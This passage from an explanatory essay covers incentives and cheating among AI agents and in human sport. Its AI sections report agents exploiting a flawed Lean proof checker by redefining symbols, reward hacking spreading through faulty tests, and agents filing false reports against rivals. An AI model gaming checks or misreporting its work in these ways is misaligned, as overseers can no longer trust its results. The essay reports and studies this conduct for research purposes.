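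Escalating the penalty is meant to stop agents from using valid reports to make up for false ones. Under the symmetric rule, two valid reports offset each false one. A fixed penalty of 3 for each false report raises the number of valid reports needed, but an agent can still file enough of them. The table shows how many false reports an agent could include among 300 without its reputation falling below 2/3, if it filed the valid ones first.

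| Rule | Penalty for f false reports | Reputation after 1 valid and 2 false | False reports possible in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | f | 0.50 | 100 |
| Fixed multiple | 3f | 0.30 | 42 |
| Escalating | 3 · f(f + 1)/2 | 0.23 | 9 |

Under the escalating rule, an honest agent that makes occasional mistakes also loses influence over time, even if nearly all its reports are correct, because old mistakes never expire and each new one carries a larger penalty. This matters little in a 15-round simulation, but a permanent platform might need to let old mistakes expire.

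### How well the rules worked

To compare the systems, Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that each one removed. On their scale, removing agents at random scores 1. A system that always removed twice as large a share of violators as of compliant agents would score 2. The tests covered 12 settings, combining the three environments with the four kinds of bad agent. These are the scores for fine-tuned agents and for agents that had explicit instructions to abuse reports:

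| System | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Marketing, told to abuse | Chatbots, told to abuse | Fishing, told to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
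| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Backfire came first in five settings and EscRepVote in four, but Backfire did worse than random removal with fine-tuned chatbots. Backfire works best when bad agents file so many false reports that they quickly get themselves removed. When honest mistakes make up more of the rejected reports, it removes too many good agents. A platform that doesn't know what kind of misconduct to expect therefore has a reason to prefer EscRepVote, which is more consistent.

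Small differences in these scores mean little because each result combines only eight simulations per setting. In a separate test with the same settings but four simulations, EscRepVote scored 3.40 instead of 2.76 with fine-tuned marketing agents. Scores also varied erratically with k. With the mildest instructions in the chatbot environment, they were 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64 for k = 1, 3, 5 and 7. The evidence for tracking reputations in general is stronger than the evidence for any particular penalty.

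The scores measure how well a system removes violators, not whether it makes the remaining agents behave better. Penalties in the reward, as in Gran Turismo, change what an agent learns, but these agents did not learn between runs, and the platform never told them whether a report had passed the check. Agents trained against EscRepVote might become more honest, or they might learn to file valid reports until a false one was worth the risk. Ye and Steinhardt also note that a capable attacker could try to fool the checker directly, which none of their bad agents was designed to do.

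In early trials of the chatbot environment, good agents focused on answering the request and rarely reported even obvious violations by their opponents. Ye and Steinhardt therefore added a reminder to consider whether the last opponent had done anything worth reporting.

### A hundred agents and a faulty proof checker

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a study in which agents reported cheating, though they had not been told to report it. The study placed 100 agents in a simulated research conference with 71 mathematical problems. Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, reports that all the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read accepted proofs in a shared library. Their instructions forbade attempts to get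 around the checks.

The agents were supposed to work together, but the setup also made them compete, because a problem closed permanently once the system accepted a solution. After the group correctly solved 37 problems, one agent found that it could redefine mathematical symbols inside its submission and turn a hard problem into a trivial one. The checks accepted the result, and the false proof went into the library, where other agents could study it. Over about 27 minutes, the trick spread and the agents used it to "solve" the other 34 problems.

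According to Kumari, 9% of the agents exploited the flaw, and another 5% began to do so after first following the rules. About 24% became whistleblowers, and 62% remained unaware of the trick. Whistleblowers therefore outnumbered exploiters by 24 to 14. The whistleblowers examined suspicious proofs, warned others and filed bug reports. Some proposed that cheats should lose their credit and that the affected problems should be reopened.

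These objections had no effect on the result. The agents couldn't withdraw a false proof or penalise whoever had submitted it, and nobody was monitoring the complaints as they came in. One whistleblower stopped work until someone restored the integrity of the system, and another left the simulation. An agent trained only to win would have little reason to do either, since both leave the remaining problems to the cheats.

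The agents were told to produce genuine proofs, but the system rewarded whoever first submitted a proof that was accepted. They had not been trained to win this contest or told to win at any cost. Some honest agents began cheating after they saw false proofs succeed, and came to treat the automatic checks as the real rules. The percentages come from a single group of 100 agents running on one model, so they may not apply elsewhere.

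DeepMind's researchers propose giving such groups graduated sanctions and a way to make collective decisions, according to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* They also argue that agents without an open channel will look for a hidden one. Ye and Steinhardt's results suggest a difficulty with sanctions, because if whistleblowers could have removed other agents, the cheats could have used the same power against them. A sanction would need a reliable check of the disputed proof, which the original system lacked.

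### How far warnings help

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what makes cheating spread. Agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The agents worked as teammates, so the spread of cheating in these experiments did not depend on competition between them.

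In one set of experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat but left the cheats visible, 59 of 172 agents still cheated. Agents may have inferred from the record that cheating was permitted and learned from it how to cheat.

A warning from an honest agent helped most when it came before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the system had accepted the earlier cheat, but 82% did if the record marked it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, one agent cheated in every round and 64 submitted honest code. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared to the other agents, 30% of them were cheating if the honest agents had posted no warnings, compared with 12% if they had.

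Vaid had planted those 64 honest agents, so this experiment measures the effect of warnings, not how many agents would give them unprompted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, usually copied the cheat.

### Practice with pointless rules

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about cheating, complaints and punishment before they enter any of these simulations. But an agent that starts with random weights has to learn both how to follow a rule and how to enforce it. Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied such agents at DeepMind in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, and found that a group can benefit from what they call a "silly rule", one that does no harm when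 broken, apart from the disapproval this provokes. Human examples include rules about who may wear a skirt or what people may wear on their heads.

A silly rule can help because it gives agents more practice at enforcement. Suppose agents break an important rule in one encounter out of 100 and a silly one in ten out of 100. With both rules, an agent gets 11 chances per 100 encounters to learn to recognise and punish an offender, instead of the one it would get from the important rule alone. The skill carries over to the important rule, and in Koster and colleagues' simulations this could make the whole group better off.

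A pointless rule gives agents useful practice only if enforcement is hard to learn. A model that already knows how to write a bug report would presumably gain little from practising on a dress code. Pointless rules also take up agents' time and lead them to punish conduct that harms nobody. The extra practice would not by itself prevent false accusations, which can be as useful as true ones to an agent that has become good at getting others punished.

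Koster and colleagues trained each agent to increase its own reward, not to beat an opponent. In these studies, only El and Zou's models were trained on who had won, and they had no way to report or punish a rival. Ye and Steinhardt's bad agents could report or punish rivals, but they were only instructed to compete, not trained to win. No experiment has yet trained agents to win while letting their competitors report them. In such an experiment, self-play would reward a false report whenever it removed a stronger rival, and an honest report only when it improved the reporter's chances of winning.

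## Human sport: sabotage, deliberate losing and changes of rule

Sport rewarded people for winning long before programmers rewarded software for it, and its records are unusually good. Leagues change their rules on known dates, referees record fouls, and results are public. Sociologists and economists have used these records to study how people behave when winning becomes more valuable.

### Merton and Simmel

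Merton (1938), in *Social Structure and Anomie*, distinguished the goals a society teaches its members to pursue from the means it approves for reaching them. When a society emphasises success much more than fair methods, its members increasingly choose whatever works best, and the society moves towards anomie, a condition in which its norms lose their influence.

Merton used athletics to illustrate what happens when victory is all that counts. A footballer secretly punches the other team's star, a wrestler disables his opponent with an illegal hold, and alumni quietly pay for students whose talents are mostly athletic. In the most extreme case, people cheat at solitaire, which has no opponent. An agent whose only objective is to win is in a similar position, but Merton's cheats know they are breaking the rules and usually hide it.

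*Anomie and Strain* (2003) separates two theories that Merton sometimes conflated. According to the theory of anomie, the norms of a whole group weaken when it stresses goals over means, which suggests that raising the value of a win will lead to more foul play in general. The theory of strain is that people who cannot reach the goal by approved means are more likely to use others, which suggests that the weaker side will foul more.

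Georg Simmel had taken a more favourable view of competition in his 1903 essay *Soziologie der Konkurrenz*, which Helle (2008) translated into English. He was mainly interested in rivals who want something from a third party. A merchant who ruins a competitor's reputation gains nothing if customers stop wanting the product, and a suitor who drives away his rival may still be rejected. Such rivals have to study the people they want to please. Simmel thought competition could do "what normally only love can accomplish" and uncover a person's wishes before that person was aware of them.

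Simmel also recognised that rivals waste effort on each other, and that artists, teachers and journalists may lower their standards to follow the moods of a crowd. He excluded sabotage from his definition of competition because someone who injures a rival directly is no longer competing with him. He expected law and morality to keep contests within these limits.

In most sports, however, the spectators don't choose the winner. A football club can win by fouling even if the crowd hates it, so Simmel's argument applies more directly to the clubs' competition for spectators than to the match.

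### Why a bigger prize encourages sabotage

*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) defines sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that reduces a rival's chance of winning. Economists explain it with a model of tournaments that Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen introduced in 1981 to study promotions at work. In their model, two workers compete for a higher wage, and the one who produces more gets it. Lazear added sabotage to the model in 1989.

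Suppose each player chooses an amount of effort, e, which improves their own result, and an amount of sabotage, s, which worsens the other's. Luck also affects both results. Player 1 wins with probability G(e₁ + s₁ − e₂ − s₂), where G rises from 0 to 1 as player 1's advantage grows, and its slope g shows how much a little more advantage helps. The difference between the winner's and loser's prizes is D, and the costs of effort and sabotage are c(e) and k(s). The result takes three lines:

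1. Player 1 maximises D · G(e₁ + s₁ − e₂ − s₂) − c(e₁) − k(s₁).
2. At the best choice, a little more of either brings in exactly what it costs: D · g(e₁ + s₁ − e₂ − s₂) = c′(e₁) = k′(s₁).
3. Two equal players make the same choices, so their advantages cancel out and D · g(0) = c′(e) = k′(s).

Here c′ and k′ are the costs of one more unit of effort and of sabotage, respectively. If these costs rise as a player does more, a larger prize gap D increases both effort and sabotage.

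For example, let g(0) be 0.1, the cost of effort e²/2 and the cost of sabotage s². With a prize gap of 10, each player chooses 1 unit of effort and 0.5 of sabotage. With a gap of 15, they choose 1.5 and 0.75, but each still wins half the time. If sabotage cost only s²/2, players would choose equal amounts of effort and sabotage, and the extra sabotage from a larger gap would cancel out all the extra effort.

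Lazear concluded that employers whose workers can harm one another have a reason to keep pay differences small. A sport can instead raise the cost of sabotage. In the example, doubling that cost halves the amount of sabotage without reducing effort.

Catching more offenders can deter fouls. Palacios-Huerta, in *Tras la senda de Galileo*, describes a study by McCormick and Tollison of American basketball, where a third referee was added to the existing two in 1978. The number of recorded fouls fell by more than 30%, even though three referees could see more fouls than two. The players evidently became more careful, though referees may also have changed which fouls they called.

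Applying the model to self-play requires setting both c and k to zero, because a policy that trains only to win doesn't tire or pay fines. The only disadvantage of sabotage is that the policy could have used the same move for something more useful. Doubling the reward for a win then doesn't change the best policy, because the reward has no other terms. The relative size of the terms did matter in GT Sophy's reward, which included collision penalties.

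Professional golf provides a test of effort because players have little opportunity to sabotage each other. Ehrenberg and Bognanno found that the level and distribution of prize money affected professionals' scores on the American tour. The model also predicts less effort when players are unequal, since a small improvement is then less likely to decide the winner. According to Palacios-Huerta, a study by Brown found that other golfers took about 0.8 more strokes over a tournament when Tiger Woods played.

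### Three points for a win

Football leagues traditionally gave two points for a win and one for a draw. England raised the value of a win to three points in 1981. FIFA, football's world governing body, did the same for the 1994 World Cup, and leagues around the world adopted the change from 1995. The change was meant to encourage attacking play.

Suppose a match is level near the end, and attacking gives a team a 20% chance of scoring the deciding goal and a 30% chance of conceding it. Under the old rule, scoring gained the team one point and conceding lost it one, so attacking lost 0.1 points on average. Under the new rule, scoring gains two points and conceding still loses one, so attacking gains 0.1 points on average.

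A leading team that concedes an equaliser now loses two points instead of one. A foul that removes a 10% chance of an equaliser therefore saves 0.2 points instead of 0.1, while the punishment is the same as before. So the rule gives level teams a reason to attack, but it also gives leading teams a stronger reason to stop the other side.

Soccer matches used to be worth two points in total, whatever the result. Under the three-point rule, a decisive match is worth three points and a draw is still worth two. *Changing rewards in contests* describes this as a change from a zero-sum to a non-zero-sum rule. Two equal teams now average 1.5 points each from decisive matches and one from draws, so both would rather avoid a draw, as in Shapley's version of rock-paper-scissors.

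In their 2005 working paper *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Garicano and Palacios-Huerta studied the change in the Spanish league. Football might have become rougher in those years anyway, so they also looked at how the same teams played in another competition, where the incentives had not changed. For example, if fouls had risen by three a match in the league and by one in the other competition, they would have attributed two of the three extra fouls to the new rule.

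The teams did put more effort into attacking, with more shots and corner kicks. They also committed more fouls and received more yellow cards, and the number of goals did not change. Once ahead, teams brought on more defenders, scored less and allowed their opponents fewer attempts.

This comparison is more convincing than a before-and-after count, but teams may have carried their new habits from the league into the other competition, which would make the measured effect of the rule too small. The estimate could also be wrong in either direction if the other competition became cleaner or rougher for unrelated reasons.

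Del Corral, Prieto-Rodriguez and Simmons (2010) also studied Spanish football in *The effect of incentives on sabotage*. They found that winning teams became more likely to commit offences punishable by a sending-off. This fits the calculation above, since the new rule raised the value of protecting a lead.

Results from other countries disagree about goals and draws:

| Study | Matches covered | Draws | Goals |
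|---|---|---|---|
| Garicano and Palacios-Huerta | Spanish league | – | No net change |
| *The Law of Unintended Consequences in Soccer* | European leagues, 1990–1997 | Fewer | No increase |
| *Incentives and Outcomes in a Strategic Setting* | 35 countries over 30 years | Fewer | More |
| *Why the three-point rule failed* | 24 countries, 118,148 matches | Slightly fewer | – |

*The Law of Unintended Consequences in Soccer* explains its result much as in the example above, with other incentives offsetting the greater reward for breaking a tie. Teams that had relied most on draws attacked much more in away games. *Incentives and Outcomes in a Strategic Setting* (2010) found a statistically significant rise in goals, and its much larger sample is a good reason to doubt that the Spanish result holds everywhere. Neither finding about goals shows whether fouls increased.

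*Why the three-point rule failed to sufficiently reduce the number of draws* reports that 18% more matches ended in a draw than its model predicted. It attributes the excess to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A team that is drawing already has one point and may be reluctant to risk it, even when doing so would gain more points on average. An agent that maximises its expected points would take that risk.

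*Do the Three-Point Victory and Golden Goal Rules Make Soccer More Exciting?* argues from theory that the three-point rule encourages teams to attack late in a level game but to play cautiously at the start, when conceding a goal means having to come from behind. A league that judged the rule only by goals in the last ten minutes could therefore overestimate how well it worked.

The Spanish evidence supports Merton's idea that stressing victory encourages illegitimate methods. It also shows the limits of Simmel's argument about competition for a third party's favour. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found that teams that sabotaged more reduced attendance at their opponents' home stadiums, and that attendance suffered after the rule change. The visiting team could gain points from a foul while the home club lost ticket sales. El and Zou's simulated customers, unlike the spectators, chose the winner,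 but they could not check its claims. Such competition serves the third party best when that party both decides the result and can judge what it is getting.

### Who fouls, and who collides

The strain theory predicts that the side with less chance of winning fairly will foul more. *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Contestants* (Deutscher, Frick and colleagues, 2013) reaches the same prediction through economics. A favourite gains more from playing well, so it puts more effort into that, while an underdog has more reason to disrupt its opponent's play. In German professional football, favourites won more tackles fairly and underdogs committed more fouls. But underdogs also tend to have the ball less, which gives them more opportunities to foul.

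The current score affects fouls as well. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes research that treats a foul as a quick decision in which the defender weighs the danger of an attack against the risk of punishment. Players were 12% more likely to foul when their team was ahead, more than the researchers considered strictly rational. They too suggest loss aversion, because the leading team has something to lose. Underdogs may still foul more over a whole match, even though players are more likely to foul when ahead.

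In Formula One, a foul can be much more dangerous. *Escalation of competition into conflict in competitive networks of Formula One drivers* (Piezunka, Lee, Haynes and Bothner, 2018) analysed collisions between pairs of drivers from 1970 to 2014 and measured how similar the two drivers' records were against everyone else. Two drivers who usually beat and lost to the same rivals had nearly the same standing in the sport.

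Such pairs were more likely to collide. The researchers tested whether this was because similar drivers race close together or compete for the same place in the championship, and found that neither fully explained the effect. They argue that when two people have almost the same status, it is unclear which of them should give way, and each has a reason to settle the matter. The effect was strongest among drivers of similar age, among better drivers, and where the status hierarchy was stable. The data cannot show what a driver intended, and many collisions are accidents.

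This doesn't contradict the German football study, because Deutscher and colleagues asked which of two unequal teams fouls more, while Piezunka and colleagues asked which pairs of drivers are most likely to collide. The tournament model also predicts that equal competitors will do each other the most damage, because a small advantage matters most between them. In the model they do this to win the prize, but the Formula One study suggests that people also fight over rank when no official prize depends on it. Two copies of a policy are as equal as competitors can be, but this second motive would apply to them only if their reward included rank.

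### Matches that a team wanted to lose

In most tournaments, winning a match helps a team win the tournament. A match win then works much like a shaped reward, an intermediate target that usually helps achieve the real one. Two famous cases show what athletes do when winning a match would hurt their chances in the tournament.

At the London Olympics in 2012, women's doubles badminton began with groups of four pairs, and the top two in each group went through to the quarter-finals. A pair's place in the quarter-final draw depended on whether it finished first or second. By the last day of group matches, the Chinese top seeds, Wang Xiaoli and Yu Yang, and their South Korean opponents had already qualified. China's other pair had unexpectedly finished second in its group, and if Wang and Yu won, the two Chinese pairs could meet before the final.

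Wang and Yu served into the net and hit easy shots out. The South Koreans soon did the same. The longest rally of the first game lasted four strokes, and the crowd booed. The South Koreans eventually won. In a later match, another South Korean pair and an Indonesian pair both tried to lose, because the winner would face Wang and Yu in the quarter-finals.

Suppose both pairs in a group match have already qualified, and the winner will play Wang and Yu next. If a pair has a 20% chance of beating Wang and Yu and a 50% chance of beating its other possible opponent, losing the group match raises its chance of reaching the semi-final from 20% to 50%. The players were still trying to win a medal, and losing the group match gave them a better chance of doing so.

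The Badminton World Federation disqualified all four pairs for failing to use their best efforts and for conduct harmful to the sport. For the next Olympics, it added a draw after the group stage to decide whom the second-placed pairs would meet. A pair could no longer choose its opponent by losing on purpose, but it might still lose deliberately if it preferred a random opponent to a particular one.

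In *Losing to Win*, Yates describes the other case, from the qualifying round of the 1994 Caribbean Cup. The organisers wanted every match to have a winner, so a level match went to extra time, where the first goal, called the "golden goal", ended the game and counted as two.

Barbados had to beat Grenada by two goals to finish top of its group. It led 2–0 until Grenada scored with about seven minutes left. A one-goal win would put Barbados out of the tournament. With a few minutes to go, its players deliberately scored an own goal to make it 2–2.

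If Barbados had a 5% chance of scoring again in normal time and an even chance of winning in extra time, the own goal raised its chance of qualifying from 5% to 50%. Grenada's players understood that either a 3–2 win or a 3–2 defeat would send them through, so they tried to score in both nets, and Barbados had to defend both. The match stayed level until Barbados scored in extra time, which made the final score 4–2.

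Counting a golden goal once would have fixed this. A win in extra time would then have been by only one goal, so Barbados would have gained nothing from the own goal. At the 1998 and 2002 World Cups, a golden goal counted once.

The badminton players broke an explicit rule about trying to win. Barbados was trying to win the match as well as qualify, and scoring an own goal gave it the best chance of doing both. Punishing players afterwards helps when officials can tell that they lost on purpose, but a skilled player can make a deliberate miss look like a mistake. Changing the format removes the reason to lose, and nobody has to judge a player's intentions.

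An agent trained only on single matches would never find either trick, because losing would always lower its reward. It might find both if its simulator included the whole group stage and its reward depended on qualifying. Choosing a reward therefore includes deciding whether it covers a single match or the whole group stage.

### Penalty kicks and tennis serves

A footballer taking a penalty has to decide where to shoot at almost the same moment as the goalkeeper decides where to dive. If the kicker always chooses the same side, the goalkeeper will learn to dive there. This is close to rock-paper-scissors, except that the kicker usually shoots better to one side. For a right-footed player, this "natural" side is the kicker's left.

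In *Professionals Play Minimax*, Palacios-Huerta (2003) reported how often players scored for each combination of choices:

| | Goalkeeper dives to natural side | Goalkeeper dives to other side |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots to natural side | 69.9% | 92.9% |
| Kicker shoots to other side | 95.0% | 58.3% |

At the Nash equilibrium, the goalkeeper dives to the natural side often enough that the kicker scores equally often with either choice. If q is the share of dives to that side, then

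69.9q + 92.9(1 − q) = 95.0q + 58.3(1 − q),

which gives a q of about 58%. The kicker then scores about 80% of the time on either side. The corresponding calculation for the kicker gives 61% of shots to the natural side. In the data, goalkeepers dived there in about 58% of kicks and kickers shot there in about 60%.

These averages could hide players who are individually predictable. In equilibrium, a kicker should be equally likely to score on either side, since otherwise the kicker would gain by using the better side more. Each player's choices should also be independent of earlier ones, because a pattern such as regular alternation would help the opponent. Palacios-Huerta tested both predictions with 1,417 kicks and later with 9,017, and could not reject either for most players.

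That is weaker than showing that most players follow the equilibrium exactly. Suppose a player takes 30 penalties, 18 to one side and 12 to the other. Even if the player is equally likely to score on either side, chance can easily produce a gap of 15 or 20 percentage points between the two scoring rates, so the tests would miss many modest weaknesses in an individual player.

Tennis players face a similar choice when they serve to the receiver's left or right. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, found that professionals won about equally often with serves to either side. But they switched sides more often than they would have by chance. People trying to be random often make this mistake because most expect fewer repeats than real randomness produces. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2016), in *Nash at Wimbledon*, studied nearly half a million serves. Men's win rates matched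 the theory very closely and women's somewhat less closely. Higher-ranked players came closer to it than lower-ranked ones.

Practice may therefore teach athletes to vary their choices well, but the skill might be specific to their sport. Palacios-Huerta and Volij had professional footballers play a card game with the same structure as a penalty kick and concluded that the footballers played almost as the theory predicts. But Wooders reanalysed the data in 2010 and found that the professionals' choices shifted between the first and second halves of the experiment, and that students in the same experiment fitted the theory better in several ways.

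Simple self-play circles around a mixed equilibrium, as the rock-paper-scissors experiments showed. Professional athletes have some protection against this because they face many different opponents, who can watch recordings of their past choices. A penalty kicker who starts to favour the left will face goalkeepers who know it. In this respect, playing in a professional league is more like training against a population than training against the latest copy of oneself.

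### Testing new rules of chess by self-play

Football's authorities had to introduce the three-point rule before anyone could measure its effects, but self-play makes it possible to test a new chess rule before people adopt it. AlphaZero needs only the rules of a game to learn it, so in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) changed one rule at a time, trained a new version from scratch and studied the games it played against itself.

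One of the researchers was Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion. Professional chess has many draws, and players memorise long sequences of opening moves, so a game can be nearly over before either player has to think. The team wanted small changes that would make this preparation less useful but keep the game recognisable. They tested nine:

| Variant | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| No-castling | Players cannot castle (move the king and rook together to shelter the king) |
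| No-castling (10) | Players cannot castle in the first ten moves |
| Pawn one square | Pawns cannot move two squares on their first move |
| Stalemate = win | Leaving the opponent without a legal move wins instead of drawing |
| Torpedo | Pawns can move two squares from anywhere on the board |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns can also move two squares from the rank after their starting one |
| Pawn-back | Pawns can move backwards |
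| Pawn-sideways | Pawns can move sideways |
| Self-capture | Players can capture their own pieces |

For each variant, the researchers measured how often games ended in a draw, how much White gained by moving first, and how varied the openings were. They also estimated each piece's value from how well it predicted the winner. In ordinary chess, they put a knight at 3.05 pawns, a bishop at 3.33, a rook at 5.63 and a queen at 9.5, close to the values that beginners learn. In variants where pawns move more freely, pawns are more valuable, so the other pieces are worth fewer pawns.

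AlphaZero drew nearly all its slower games of ordinary chess, but some variants produced more decisive games. Torpedo did so because its pawns can advance two squares at a time and quickly threaten to become queens. Kramnik also studied sample games and described the strategies that each rule encouraged, since whether a variant was interesting to play could not be judged from statistics alone.

The self-play games suggest what very strong players might do under a new rule, but ordinary players make different mistakes. A variant that AlphaZero nearly always draws may still produce plenty of wins between people, and one that looks balanced at its level may require defence that is too difficult for an amateur. As KataGo's blind spot suggests, a rule may also seem fair only because neither copy of the program has found the way to exploit it.

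People have since tried some of these rules. In Dortmund in 2021, Kramnik played Viswanathan Anand, another former champion, in a four-game match without castling. Anand won one game and they drew the other three. Four games are too few to estimate reliably how often people would draw under this rule.

Testing single games also leaves out the incentives in a tournament. Two players may agree to a quick draw because it helps both of them in the standings, and AlphaZero's games against itself would not reveal this. To find problems like those in badminton and the Caribbean Cup, researchers would also have to simulate the scoring system and the later rounds.

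### Pressure, careers and the risk of injury

Athletes also react to pressure in ways that affect who wins. In a penalty shoot-out, two teams take turns to shoot, and a coin toss affects who goes first. Palacios-Huerta and Apesteguía found that the first team won about 60% of 269 shoot-outs. Palacios-Huerta later extended the result to 1,001 shoot-outs, and he attributes it to the stress of being behind. The finding is disputed, as Kocher, Lenz and Sutter found no significant advantage in 540 shoot-outs.

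The order A, B, B, A, used in tennis tie-breaks, might make shoot-outs fairer by sharing the advantage of going first. Football's rule-makers tried this order in 2017 and dropped it the following year. Practice may also reduce the advantage. In the Argentine league of 1988–89, every drawn match ended in a shoot-out, and going first gave no statistically significant advantage. That was only one season, so a small advantage could have gone unnoticed.

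Athletes also think beyond the current match, so players with the same reason to win it may perform differently. Palacios-Huerta describes a study comparing footballers who hoped to play for their country at the European Championship with players whose countries had not qualified. Those with a moderate chance of selection began playing better for their clubs, while those almost certain of a place got worse. The second group may have been avoiding injury, though the results alone don't prove this.

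These outside interests sometimes restrain athletes and sometimes make them more ruthless. A player may lose a contract because of a reputation for dirty play, but also because of a series of defeats. Merton's account suggests that athletes are more likely to cheat when money and admiration depend on victory alone. An agent rewarded only for winning therefore lacks some of the pressures that lead people to cheat, but also most of the reasons they have for holding back.

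Physical danger is the clearest difference. In the Formula One study, drivers of similar status were more likely than others to collide in safe weather, but not in dangerous conditions, when a crash was more likely to injure or kill them. GT Sophy, a simulated driver, could not be hurt and risked only losing time or places and receiving the collision penalties its designers had chosen.
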